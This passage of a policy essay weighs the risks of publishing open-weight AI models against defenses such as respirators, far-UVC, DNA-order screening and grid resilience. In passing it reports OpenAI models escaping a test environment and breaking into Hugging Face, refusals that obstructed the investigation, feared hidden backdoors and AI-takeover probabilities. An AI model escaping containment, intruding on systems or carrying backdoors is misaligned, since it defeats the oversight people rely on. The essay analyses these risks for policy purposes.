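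Khawam argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. One such point is advanced chips, which developers need to train strong models. Limiting chip sales can slow the next model, but it cannot stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. The American government loosened its controls in January 2026, when it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of H200-class chips to eligible Chinese customers, but in May it confirmed that licensing requirements for companies headquartered in China still applied.

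Large models need many chips, which also limits who can run them after publication. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for Kimi K3, so an amateur would have to rent them or use somebody else's service. A company that rents out hardware can check its customers' identities, even if it can't see what they do with the model. But hardware is less of a barrier for small models and for users who need only a few answers. AISI estimated that its long simulated network attack would cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

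## Defenses built in advance that make attacks survivable

Withholding a model, filtering its training data or limiting chip sales can delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Defenses built in advance aim to reduce the harm a successful attack does, whoever carries it out and whatever tools they use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country faces a 1 percent yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 10 million people. The chance of at least one within 50 years is 39 percent. If police and laboratory rules halve the yearly chance, the 50-year chance is still 22 percent, and a pandemic would still kill 10 million. If the country instead prepares so well that any outbreak kills at most 10,000, the 50-year chance stays at 39 percent, but expected deaths fall from 100,000 a year to at most 100. The pandemic would then no longer be a single-success attack, because one success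 would not be catastrophic.

| Kind of defense | Effect | Against a pandemic | Against an infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Fewer attacks get started | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Control systems separated from office networks |
| Early detection | The response begins sooner | Genetic sequencing of wastewater or air | Alarms for intruders in a network |
| Blocking spread | Each infection or failure causes fewer others | Respirators, cleaner air, germicidal light | Local grids that can run alone |
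| Recovery | The harm ends sooner | Vaccines and treatments | Restart plants, spare transformers, offline backups |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use similar categories and add adaptation, which means changing a system after a shock so that the next shock does less damage. They call current efforts uneven and largely untested, and find little evidence of how well most of them would work against AI-related harm.

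### Pushing the reproduction number below one

An epidemic grows while its reproduction number R is above one and dies out when R is below one. Measures that work independently multiply. Suppose R is 3, masks cut transmission by 40 percent, and cleaner indoor air halves what remains:

R = 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

Neither measure would be enough alone, since masks would leave R at 1.8 and cleaner air would leave it at 1.5. The table assumes five days between one generation of cases and the next.

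| Cut from masks | Further cut from cleaner air | R | What happens to 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 | They double every 3 days |
| None | 50% | 1.5 | They double every 9 days |
| 30% | 50% | 1.05 | They double every 71 days |
| 40% | 50% | 0.9 | They die out after about 900 more |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | They die out after about 300 more |

With the measures in the third row, the epidemic would still grow, but only from 100 cases to about 265 in 100 days, which leaves time to develop a vaccine. The measures in the table also work from the first day against a pathogen nobody has seen before. They have less effect on a very contagious one. If R starts at 10, the measures in the fourth row reduce it only to 3.

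### Respirators

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Kevin Esvelt (2022), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes delaying access to dangerous pathogens while countries build systems to detect outbreaks and block infection. His first priority for defense is respirators, masks that filter the air the wearer breathes, because the workers who supply food, water and power would otherwise have to choose between infection and staying home. He wants powered models comfortable enough to wear all day. He estimates that stockpiling and distributing protective equipment for essential workers, about a seventh of the population, would cost less than $300 a person. If that figure is per worker protected, the total for the United States would be under $15 billion.

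Ordinary masks have done much less than the 40 percent in the example. In a randomized trial in Bangladeshi villages in 2020 and 2021, free masks and reminders raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic COVID-19 fell by about 9 percent. Most people in those villages still wore no mask, so the trial is better evidence about persuading people to wear masks than about how well good respirators work when worn all day. Workers who have trained with their equipment and fear a deadly disease would probably do better.

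### Cleaning the air

Cleaner air requires no cooperation from the people breathing it, so it is attractive against a disease that seems too mild for people to bother avoiding. But two recent randomized trials, both in nursing homes, found little benefit.

In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested ultraviolet appliances that kill germs in passing air. They divided each of four Australian care homes into two zones and ran the appliances in one zone at a time, swapping every few weeks for about two years. Zones had 3.81 respiratory infections per six-week period with the appliances on and 4.17 with them off. This 9 percent difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 23 percent fewer infections to 9 percent more. An analysis the researchers added after the trial found 12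 percent fewer infections per week. The appliances were only in shared spaces such as corridors and dining rooms, so residents could still infect one another in their bedrooms.

The larger British trial gave portable filters to 48 homes, compared them with 47 others, and found no reduction in infections among more than 1,100 residents, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* Outside experts objected that the filters had hardly run. A home counted as compliant if its filters were on at least 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly used the quietest setting. Two of the experts separately calculated that the filters cleaned a room's air only once or twice an hour, instead of the recommended five times.

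A simple formula shows how much this matters. If fresh air replaces a room's air v times an hour and a filter cleans it another f times, the share of airborne virus that remains is

share remaining = v ÷ (v + f)

Suppose v is 1. A filter that cleans the air 1.5 times an hour and runs continuously leaves 40 percent of the virus. If it runs only a fifth of the time, it leaves an average of 88 percent. A filter that cleans the air five times an hour and runs continuously leaves 17 percent. The British result is therefore weak evidence against filtration, but good evidence of how filtration performs when busy people have to keep noisy machines running.

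The Australian result is harder to dismiss because the appliances ran continuously. If cleaner air cut transmission by only 9 percent, masks would have to cut it by 63 percent, instead of 40, to bring R from 3 to below 1. Today's devices, used only in shared rooms, are not a reliable way to halve transmission.

### Far-UVC light

Esvelt's main hope is a different kind of ultraviolet light, far-UVC, with wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometers. It kills germs but hardly penetrates the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps could shine on occupied rooms and clean the air between people as they talk. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure. The lamps can also produce ozone, and researchers have measured ozone and fine particles in a hotel room and a conference room, according to slides from the US Food and Drug Administration.

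There is still no evidence that people catch fewer diseases under far-UVC lamps. PreMiEr, a research center based at Duke University, reviewed studies in health care and found that the light reduced microbes on surfaces and in the air, but most of the studies were short and took place under controlled conditions (*Far-UVC Light Shows Promise for Hospital Disinfection, But More Evidence Needed*, 2026). A more rigorous trial will compare real lamps with identical dummies at sinks in two hospitals in La Paz, Bolivia (PreMiEr, *International Trial to Test Far-UVC Light as a Hospital Disinfection Tool*). It will look for drug-resistant germs, so it won't show whether the lamps stop a respiratory virus.

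Esvelt expects employers to pay for far-UVC because sick workers are expensive, but his figures make that doubtful for now. He puts the lamps at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters, and American losses from infectious disease at about $2,000 a year per worker. If ten people share that area, disease costs them and their employer $20,000 a year. The lamps would have to prevent between half and all of that loss to break even, while a 9 percent reduction would save $1,800.

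Far-UVC light-emitting diodes could be much cheaper, but Esvelt judged in 2022 that they had to become at least 50 times as efficient. Even at the more common germicidal wavelengths, PNNL (2026), an American national laboratory, found that the diode products it tested were orders of magnitude less efficient than mercury lamps. Buyers also struggle to find out how well products perform. PNNL's *Radiometric Testing of Germicidal UV Products, Round 2* (2026) checked makers' claims for eight fixtures, but appeared almost three years after the laboratory bought them in 2023. The limits on human exposure are unsettled too. In 2022 one standards body allowed about twenty times as much far-UVC light a day as another.

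### Genetic early warning

Most medical tests look for one known pathogen, which is why early tests missed this year's Ebola outbreak in the Congo. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as airport wastewater, and looks for anything growing exponentially. It could also reveal a disease that spreads for years before people fall ill, as HIV did.

Esvelt estimates that a system able to catch every such threat would cost a couple of billion dollars a year, and that covering air travelers alone might cost tens or hundreds of millions. SecureBio, a nonprofit he co-founded, has published studies of wastewater and indoor air sampling. More sensitive systems give earlier warning. If cases double every five days, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected gives 17 days more warning than one that detects it only when one in 1,000 is infected.

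Those 17 days are most valuable if officials can use them to distribute existing respirators. But somebody has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, and a few expensive false alarms could make officials slow to act on a real one.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This screening targets a step that a chatbot cannot perform, because advice alone does not supply the material. Esvelt estimates that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.

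Until recently, screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage, reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but identified several gaps. It does not bind privately funded buyers or cover machines already in laboratories, and it exempts very short sequences. The agency that must run it received no assured funding for the work.

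Congress could extend the DNA screening rule beyond federal grantees. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the legislative text already exists. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts under way. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt screening without a treaty.

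*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder of such work. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, one supplier in ten would miss a dangerous order. An attacker who knew which one could order from it directly, while one who had to guess would have a 10 percent chance of success on the first order and risk being reported to the police with each failure. Another target is therefore that outsiders cannot easily tell which suppliers are weak.

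AI can also weaken the screening. Researchers used protein-design software to produce variants of dangerous sequences that screening programs did not reliably catch, then repaired the programs. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an August report in which RAND recommends nine overlapping defenses because none stops every kind of attacker. Cutting off materials may stop a lone amateur, but a government's weapons program mostly has to be deterred. The hardest of the nine would take more than four years to build, many times longer than open models currently take to catch up with closed ones.

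### Keeping power and water running

There is no trial evidence for infrastructure defenses, but there are many real failures to learn from. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in through one old remote-access password. Nobody found signs that they had reached the pipeline's controls, so the separation between office and control systems seems to have held. The company still shut the pipeline down for about five days because it could not be sure. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that dividing a network into segments does almost nothing against an attacker who can strike many targets at once, unless each segment has its own passwords and suppliers.

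Manual operation has a better record. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews restored power by hand within hours. When ransomware hit the aluminum producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff ran plants manually while technicians restored systems from backups. The company refused to pay the ransom and lost roughly $70 million. Manual operation works only where equipment still has hand controls and enough staff know how to use them, and both tend to disappear as companies automate.

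A local grid that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone, called an island, keeps at least some services going. In October 2019 a California utility cut power across much of the state to avoid starting wildfires. The Blue Lake Rancheria, a Native American community, ran its own solar panels, batteries and generator, and about 10,000 people from the surrounding county came for fuel and supplies. But an island helps only if people and goods can reach it. Bengio and colleagues recall that New York's airports reopened fairly soon after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, yet flights were still delayed because employees could not get to work.

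Generators kept for restarting a grid can fail for the same reason the grid did. During the 2021 Texas freeze, more than half of the generators that operators were counting on for a restart had trouble at some point, partly because the cold that was bringing down the grid also froze equipment and cut off fuel. Backup plants need their own fuel, weatherproofing and regular tests to be dependable when the grid fails.

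Spare capacity and spare transformers can help a power grid survive a small physical attack. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. Operators rerouted the power and avoided a long blackout, although repairs took 27 days. In a US government exercise the year before, crews moved emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. An attack on dozens of sites would leave too little spare capacity and too few crews.

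Offline backups preserve data but don't necessarily make recovery fast. After ransomware hit Ireland's public health service in May 2021, the attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service still needed about four months to restore all its servers. These cases were all attacks or failures in one company, state or sector, with outside help available, so they don't show whether the same measures would hold if power, communications and fuel failed together across a whole country.

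### Defensive acceleration and its funding

Esvelt's program is one of several that put preparation first. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration." He wants people to speed up technologies that favor defenders, including air filtration, secure software and local energy supplies, rather than slow technology in general. His proposal resembles Bostrom's older idea of differential technology development, which is to build protective technologies before dangerous ones. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting an AI ability gets harder as it becomes cheaper and more people have it, so societies should also learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

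In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel apply this to open release. They support openness only alongside better safeguards, common release standards and stronger defenses in the sectors most at risk. Energy companies would raise their security standards, and DNA suppliers would screen more strictly.

Funding for resilience has been modest so far, with one possible exception. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and British government grants of up to £4 million in total. They also list a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, but it covers several causes, and they do not say how much would go to resilience. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

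### When detection moves the attack

Some defenses may make the worst outcomes more likely. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve writing for themselves, model an attacker on the financial system who divides a fixed amount of effort between two kinds of attack. Defenders can detect and stop one kind. The other does its damage instantly and permanently, like a payment that nobody can recall, so detection comes too late. The share of effort that goes to the undetectable kind is

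share = 1 ÷ (1 + (D/U)^(1/(1 − α)))

Here D and U are the returns to a unit of effort on detectable and undetectable attacks. The parameter α is between 0 and 1, and a higher α means returns shrink more slowly as the attacker puts more effort into one kind. In the table, α is 0.5, the two kinds are equally rewarding at the start, and the starting harm from each is set to 100.

| Detection spending | Attacker's effort on undetectable attacks | Detectable harm | Undetectable harm | Total |
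|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| One unit | 88% | 18 | 133 | 151 |
| Two units | 98% | 3 | 140 | 143 |

In the model, detection cuts total losses by a quarter and then a little more, but the irreversible part grows by 40 percent, which someone tracking only the total would miss. If defenders instead remove half of the opportunities for an irreversible attack, for instance by taking away an AI agent's authority to send payments, the yearly chance of such an attack falls by three quarters. This is because half as many openings remain and attackers, with less to gain, put in half the effort. Nagaraj and Lee prove that against a capable enough attacker the best detection budget is zero.

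That last result should not guide pandemic policy. A pandemic takes weeks to spread, so detection can still reduce the harm after the attack succeeds. The model also fixes the attacker's total effort, although in practice detection leads to arrests and discourages some people from trying. Its numbers are illustrative. But a narrower lesson still applies. If health agencies screen only for known pathogens, a capable attacker has a reason to choose an unknown one. Measures that don't depend on identifying the pathogen, such as respirators and clean air, don't create this incentive.

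### Rivals and upkeep

Protection can also frighten other countries. A state that can shoot down incoming missiles might feel free to strike first, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972. The Course Correct warns against a "naive" defensive acceleration that ignores such reactions, and argues that its supporters neglect the institutions that investigate threats and manage alliances. It grants that biology is partly an exception, because a lone bioterrorist has no defenses to improve and no population to alarm. The worry is more serious between states, because secretly vaccinating a population could remove the fear of infection that keeps a country from attacking, as the walls did for Stateground. Countries could reassure each other by sharing vaccines and publishing their plans.

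Preparations also decay when nothing happens, because a quiet decade makes the spending look wasteful. After 2006 California bought mobile hospitals and 50 million respirators for a future pandemic, then cut the upkeep in 2011 to save less than $6 million a year. The federal government gave out about 85 million respirators from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

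Private companies also spend too little on defense because much of the harm from an attack falls on others. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a connected network, the shortfall is largest for the best-connected firms. Communication between firms does not close it, because each firm is already doing what is best for itself. They conclude that a regulator has to set a minimum level of spending.

### Which levels of harm preparation can cap

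| Level of harm | What could keep it from getting worse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short outage | Manual operation, restart plants | Many real outages |
| Costly damage | Offline backups, separated networks | Many ransomware attacks |
| Regional collapse | Spare transformers, local grids, outside help | Small attacks and storms, never a coordinated attack on many sites |
| Pandemic | Early warning, respirators, clean air, vaccines | Strong for vaccines, weak for clean air |
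| Collapse of civilization | Protected workers who keep food, water and power going | None |
| Extinction | The same, and communities that can isolate themselves | None |

Preparation can limit the damage from the first two levels with some confidence, because societies have had practice with them many times. It could plausibly limit the damage from a regional collapse too if countries buy spares beforehand, which mostly takes money and factory time.

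How much these defenses could limit the damage from a pandemic depends on the pathogen. If it were about as contagious as the first strain of COVID-19, good respirators and moderately cleaner air could keep each infected person from infecting more than about one other, on average, while scientists develop a vaccine. Esvelt himself expects that current far-UVC lamps would not contain a new disease as contagious as measles. Even then, giving essential workers protective gear might keep power and food supplies from collapsing in a very deadly pandemic. It is also one of the few measures on the list that a government could buy using existing technology.

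## Objections to judging open release by its worst cases

Most defenses against a pandemic or a long blackout will take years to build, while open models trail closed ones by months. Some people therefore want to restrict open release until the defenses are ready. Critics object that worst cases are a bad basis for this decision, but the strength of their objections depends on the rule being proposed. A blanket rule would forbid publishing the weights of any capable model, while a narrower rule would hold back a model only if tests show that it makes an attack with mass deaths materially easier.

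### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify a figure for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links them to large ones. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar cases nor a reliable theory, so they rely on personal judgment.

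Those judgments vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent. Participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's track record does not show whether their estimates of small risks can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. This floor affects only about one question in a hundred and worsens the score on each by roughly a hundredth of a point, so the two forecasters' average scores differ by about 0.0001 points. Luck moves a single score by about 0.3 points, and its effect on the average shrinks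 with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart. Someone who overstates small risks a thousandfold could therefore have an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of AI risk are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and one of their examples of such a restriction is asking companies to give up open models because of a speculative risk.

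Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities to such events can still help policymakers. A reader of the original essay pointed out that if the forecasts are worthless, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Missing data can also push estimates down. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

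A better reply is that a developer cannot avoid betting on a probability by declining to state one. Take the earlier example of a model that saves 1,000 lives a year but might enable a pandemic that kills 80 million people:

break-even chance = 1,000 ÷ 80,000,000 = 1 in 80,000 a year

If lives are all that matters, the decision to publish depends on whether the release adds more or less than this threshold to the yearly chance of the pandemic. If every credible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold, the decision is easy despite the uncertainty. But the estimates may fall on both sides. Righetti's central figures imply that AI coaching adds almost 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic, while the bottom of the range is no higher than the estimate without AI.

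The objection is strongest against the forecasts it targets, which concern extinction caused by an AI system that nobody can control. Past epidemics and laboratory trials provide some evidence about pandemics, though not about how many people would attempt an attack. The objection therefore defeats any rule that needs an exact probability, such as a numerical limit on yearly pandemic risk, but it is much weaker against a rule that responds to test results.

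In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the same two researchers propose choosing policies that would be helpful, or at least harmless, even if their assumptions are wrong. Better early warning meets that standard. They admit that promoting open models may not meet it, because doing so could make a future superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously recommend promoting open models while being ready to change course, though for open weights that can only mean stopping later releases.

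The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Kapoor and Narayanan's premises, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. That dispute matters less for misuse than for jobs because, as Kapoor and Narayanan grant in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology.

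### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and promises Pascal a huge reward tomorrow if he hands over his wallet today. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until the expected value favors handing over the wallet.

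Narayanan and Kapoor object that if the loss from extinction includes everyone who might ever live, preventing it becomes everyone's top priority, however small the chance. A rule based on this reasoning would forbid almost any new technology, because someone can always imagine how it could lead to extinction.

Governments have tried before to restrict information and software out of fear. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized posting any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also controlled exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption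 now protects online banking and shopping. Similarly, if a rule had forbidden publishing the genome of any dangerous virus, Moderna could not have designed its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists posted the sequence.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to escape the mugger. One is bounded utility, which puts a ceiling on how bad any outcome can count. For example, a catastrophe that kills N people could count as

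N × C ÷ (N + C)

deaths, where C is the ceiling, here one billion. Small numbers hardly change, and no number, however large, can count as more than a billion. Another is a probability floor, below which people treat a risk as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The table gives the expected deaths a year from publishing a model under each method. The release again saves 1,000 lives a year, so it is worthwhile only where the figure is below 1,000.

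| Yearly chance and loss | Plain expected deaths | With a ceiling of one billion | With a floor of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, 80 million deaths | 80,000 | 74,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100,000, 80 million deaths | 800 | 740 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000, extinction with 10^16 future lives | 100 billion | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 in a billion, extinction with 10^16 future lives | 10 million | 1 | 0 |

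Plain expected value rules out the release in the last row, which is the mugger's case, while both remedies permit it. Every method rules out the release in the first row. A pandemic with a 1 in 1,000 chance is not a Pascal-type risk. Extinction isn't one either if only people now alive are counted, because the loss then cannot exceed 8 billion lives. A 1 in a billion annual chance of killing everyone would amount to 8 expected deaths a year.

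Each remedy has drawbacks. With the ceiling in the table, a disaster that kills 4 billion people counts as 800 million deaths and one that kills all 8 billion counts as 889 million, so the second 4 billion people count for only a ninth as much as the first. The choice of ceiling is also arbitrary. A floor lets people divide a large risk into pieces too small to count. If each release adds 1 in 200,000 to the yearly risk, each falls below Buffon's floor, but a hundred of them add 1 in 2,000, five times the floor. Applying the floor to all releases together avoids this, but then no single developer can use it to excuse its own model.

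Under an evidence threshold, a risk would count only once somebody had shown that it was real, however large the possible loss, for instance in a trial where a model helped people complete a difficult step of an attack. The mugger fails this test because he offers only a larger promise. The rule would also have allowed encryption and bomb-making instructions, since nobody had shown how either could lead to millions of deaths. The drawback, as with NTIA's plan to monitor open models, is that conclusive evidence might come only from the attack itself. A threshold would also give developers a reason not to test for risks, unless somebody required them to.

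### Dangers on the side of restriction

Anyone who judges open release by its worst cases has to judge restriction by its worst cases too. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that if only a few companies are allowed to hold powerful models, many services will depend on the same models, and a single flaw could affect them all. It gives the example of the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

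Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and utilities all rely on one model, with a 1 percent chance a year that a hidden flaw disables everything built on it. If they split evenly among five models with unrelated flaws, each with the same 1 percent risk, the chance that at least one model fails in a year rises to about 5 percent, but the chance that all five fail falls to 1 in 10 billion. Someone who fears the largest losses should prefer five models. By the same arithmetic, however, having more models raises the risk of misuse, because attackers need only one that will help them.

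Two recent events show the danger of depending on a provider. A government order cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, and Hugging Face ran into refusals when it studied its July break-in. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Users of downloaded models are less exposed to both problems, but open release does not guarantee variety in the models people use. A July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models, and warns of hidden backdoors that audits might miss.

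Concentrated power is a more serious concern. Brookings warns that a handful of closed providers would gain too much influence, including over their own regulators. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) calls open models one of the few checks on the leading laboratories, although it mainly argues that open models defeat most of the protections those laboratories propose. A small group with sole access to very powerful AI might keep its power permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

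Open models are a limited check on such a group, because running many copies of a strong model takes far more hardware than ordinary people have. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing other models would not prevent that. Open release could also lead to repression. Some forecasters expect governments to use advanced AI to find terrorists who misuse an open model, which, as the 2026 essay points out, would probably mean monitoring people all over the world. A government that has just suffered a terrible attack would find such monitoring easier to justify.

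### Greenblatt's trade

Restricting release also limits safety research, because only a company's own staff can fully examine a closed model. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued on this basis that open release could lower total risk even if it caused many deaths.

Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help amateurs with biological weapons. He estimated that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of that estimate came from a small added chance, somewhat over 0.1 percent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. A 0.1 percent chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest has to come from a somewhat higher chance or from worse pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life, he valued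 the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the economic benefits of open weights were that large.

But Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30 percent, and expected AI takeover and other causes to kill roughly 20 percent of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. He thought open models would reduce this danger by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. At his estimate, five years of releases would kill 500,000 people. The table shows how much the releases would have to reduce the larger danger to offset those deaths. The last two rows use the tournament's median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI.

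| Share of humanity expected to die | Expected deaths | Reduction needed to save 500,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.6 billion | 0.03% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 240 million | 0.2% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 30 million | 1.6% |

By Greenblatt's figures, the lives saved by open releases would equal the lives lost if the releases reduced the danger from AI by 0.03 percent. However, nobody could measure a change that small, or even confirm that it was a reduction. Greenblatt grants that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful. If the net effect were to raise the danger by 0.03 percent, the releases would cause a net loss of a million lives. His argument also depends on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

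The research benefit may not require publishing the strongest models. One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Developers can also remove virology from a small model's training data at little commercial cost. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain, and said it would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

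He did not campaign for such releases, which he described as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He wanted developers to test for biological risks, filter out virology data and support screening of DNA orders. He thought open weights would probably be harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half or survive and copy themselves without human help. Anyone who uses his argument to defend a release now has to show that the model can't yet do either.

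### Whether restriction is futile

Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control open weights, then access to closed models, and perhaps the movements of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They think it is better to defend against the later stages of an attack, such as obtaining materials, where the same measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

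Resilience, their preferred alternative, has a similar weakness, since they admit that the federal government has done little to build it. They attribute this partly to slow procedures and the many officials who can block a decision. If restriction can gain only a few months and governments would take years to prepare, neither approach is enough alone.

A few months can still be worth having. Suppose a model would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic with 10 million deaths by 0.1 percentage points. Delaying every comparable open model by six months would then prevent

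0.001 × 10,000,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 expected deaths

but the world would also lose six months of the models' benefits. If only one developer waits and another publishes after a month, the delay prevents about 800. A delay also holds back amateurs, the main source of added risk in Righetti's estimates, for much longer than it does states.

The futility objection defeats some actual proposals. In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a measure that would still let everyone else download them. Amodei, who has voiced more concern about biological attacks than most of his competitors, opposed the ban because terrorists are unlikely to be working through legitimate American businesses.

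### The campaign for open models in 2026

On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to oppose the rumored ban and share an open letter, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The letter, published on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), eventually had more than 270 signatories by Microsoft's count, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Many of them sell chips, cloud computing or software that benefits from cheap models. Anthropic, which mainly sells access to closed models, did not sign.

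The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can control or reliably trace modified copies. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable tools, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They draw their examples from computer security and do not discuss biological attacks.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control over their data, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thinks China might agree to this because it fears biological attacks too.

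The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, argued in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) that governments should hold organizations responsible for how they use a model, not for how its developer released it. This works for a bank that carelessly deploys a chatbot, but it does little against someone who starts a pandemic, because no later penalty can undo the harm and the attacker may not expect to survive. BSA seems to accept an exception, since its July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee supported narrow safeguards for frontier models that pose national security risks.

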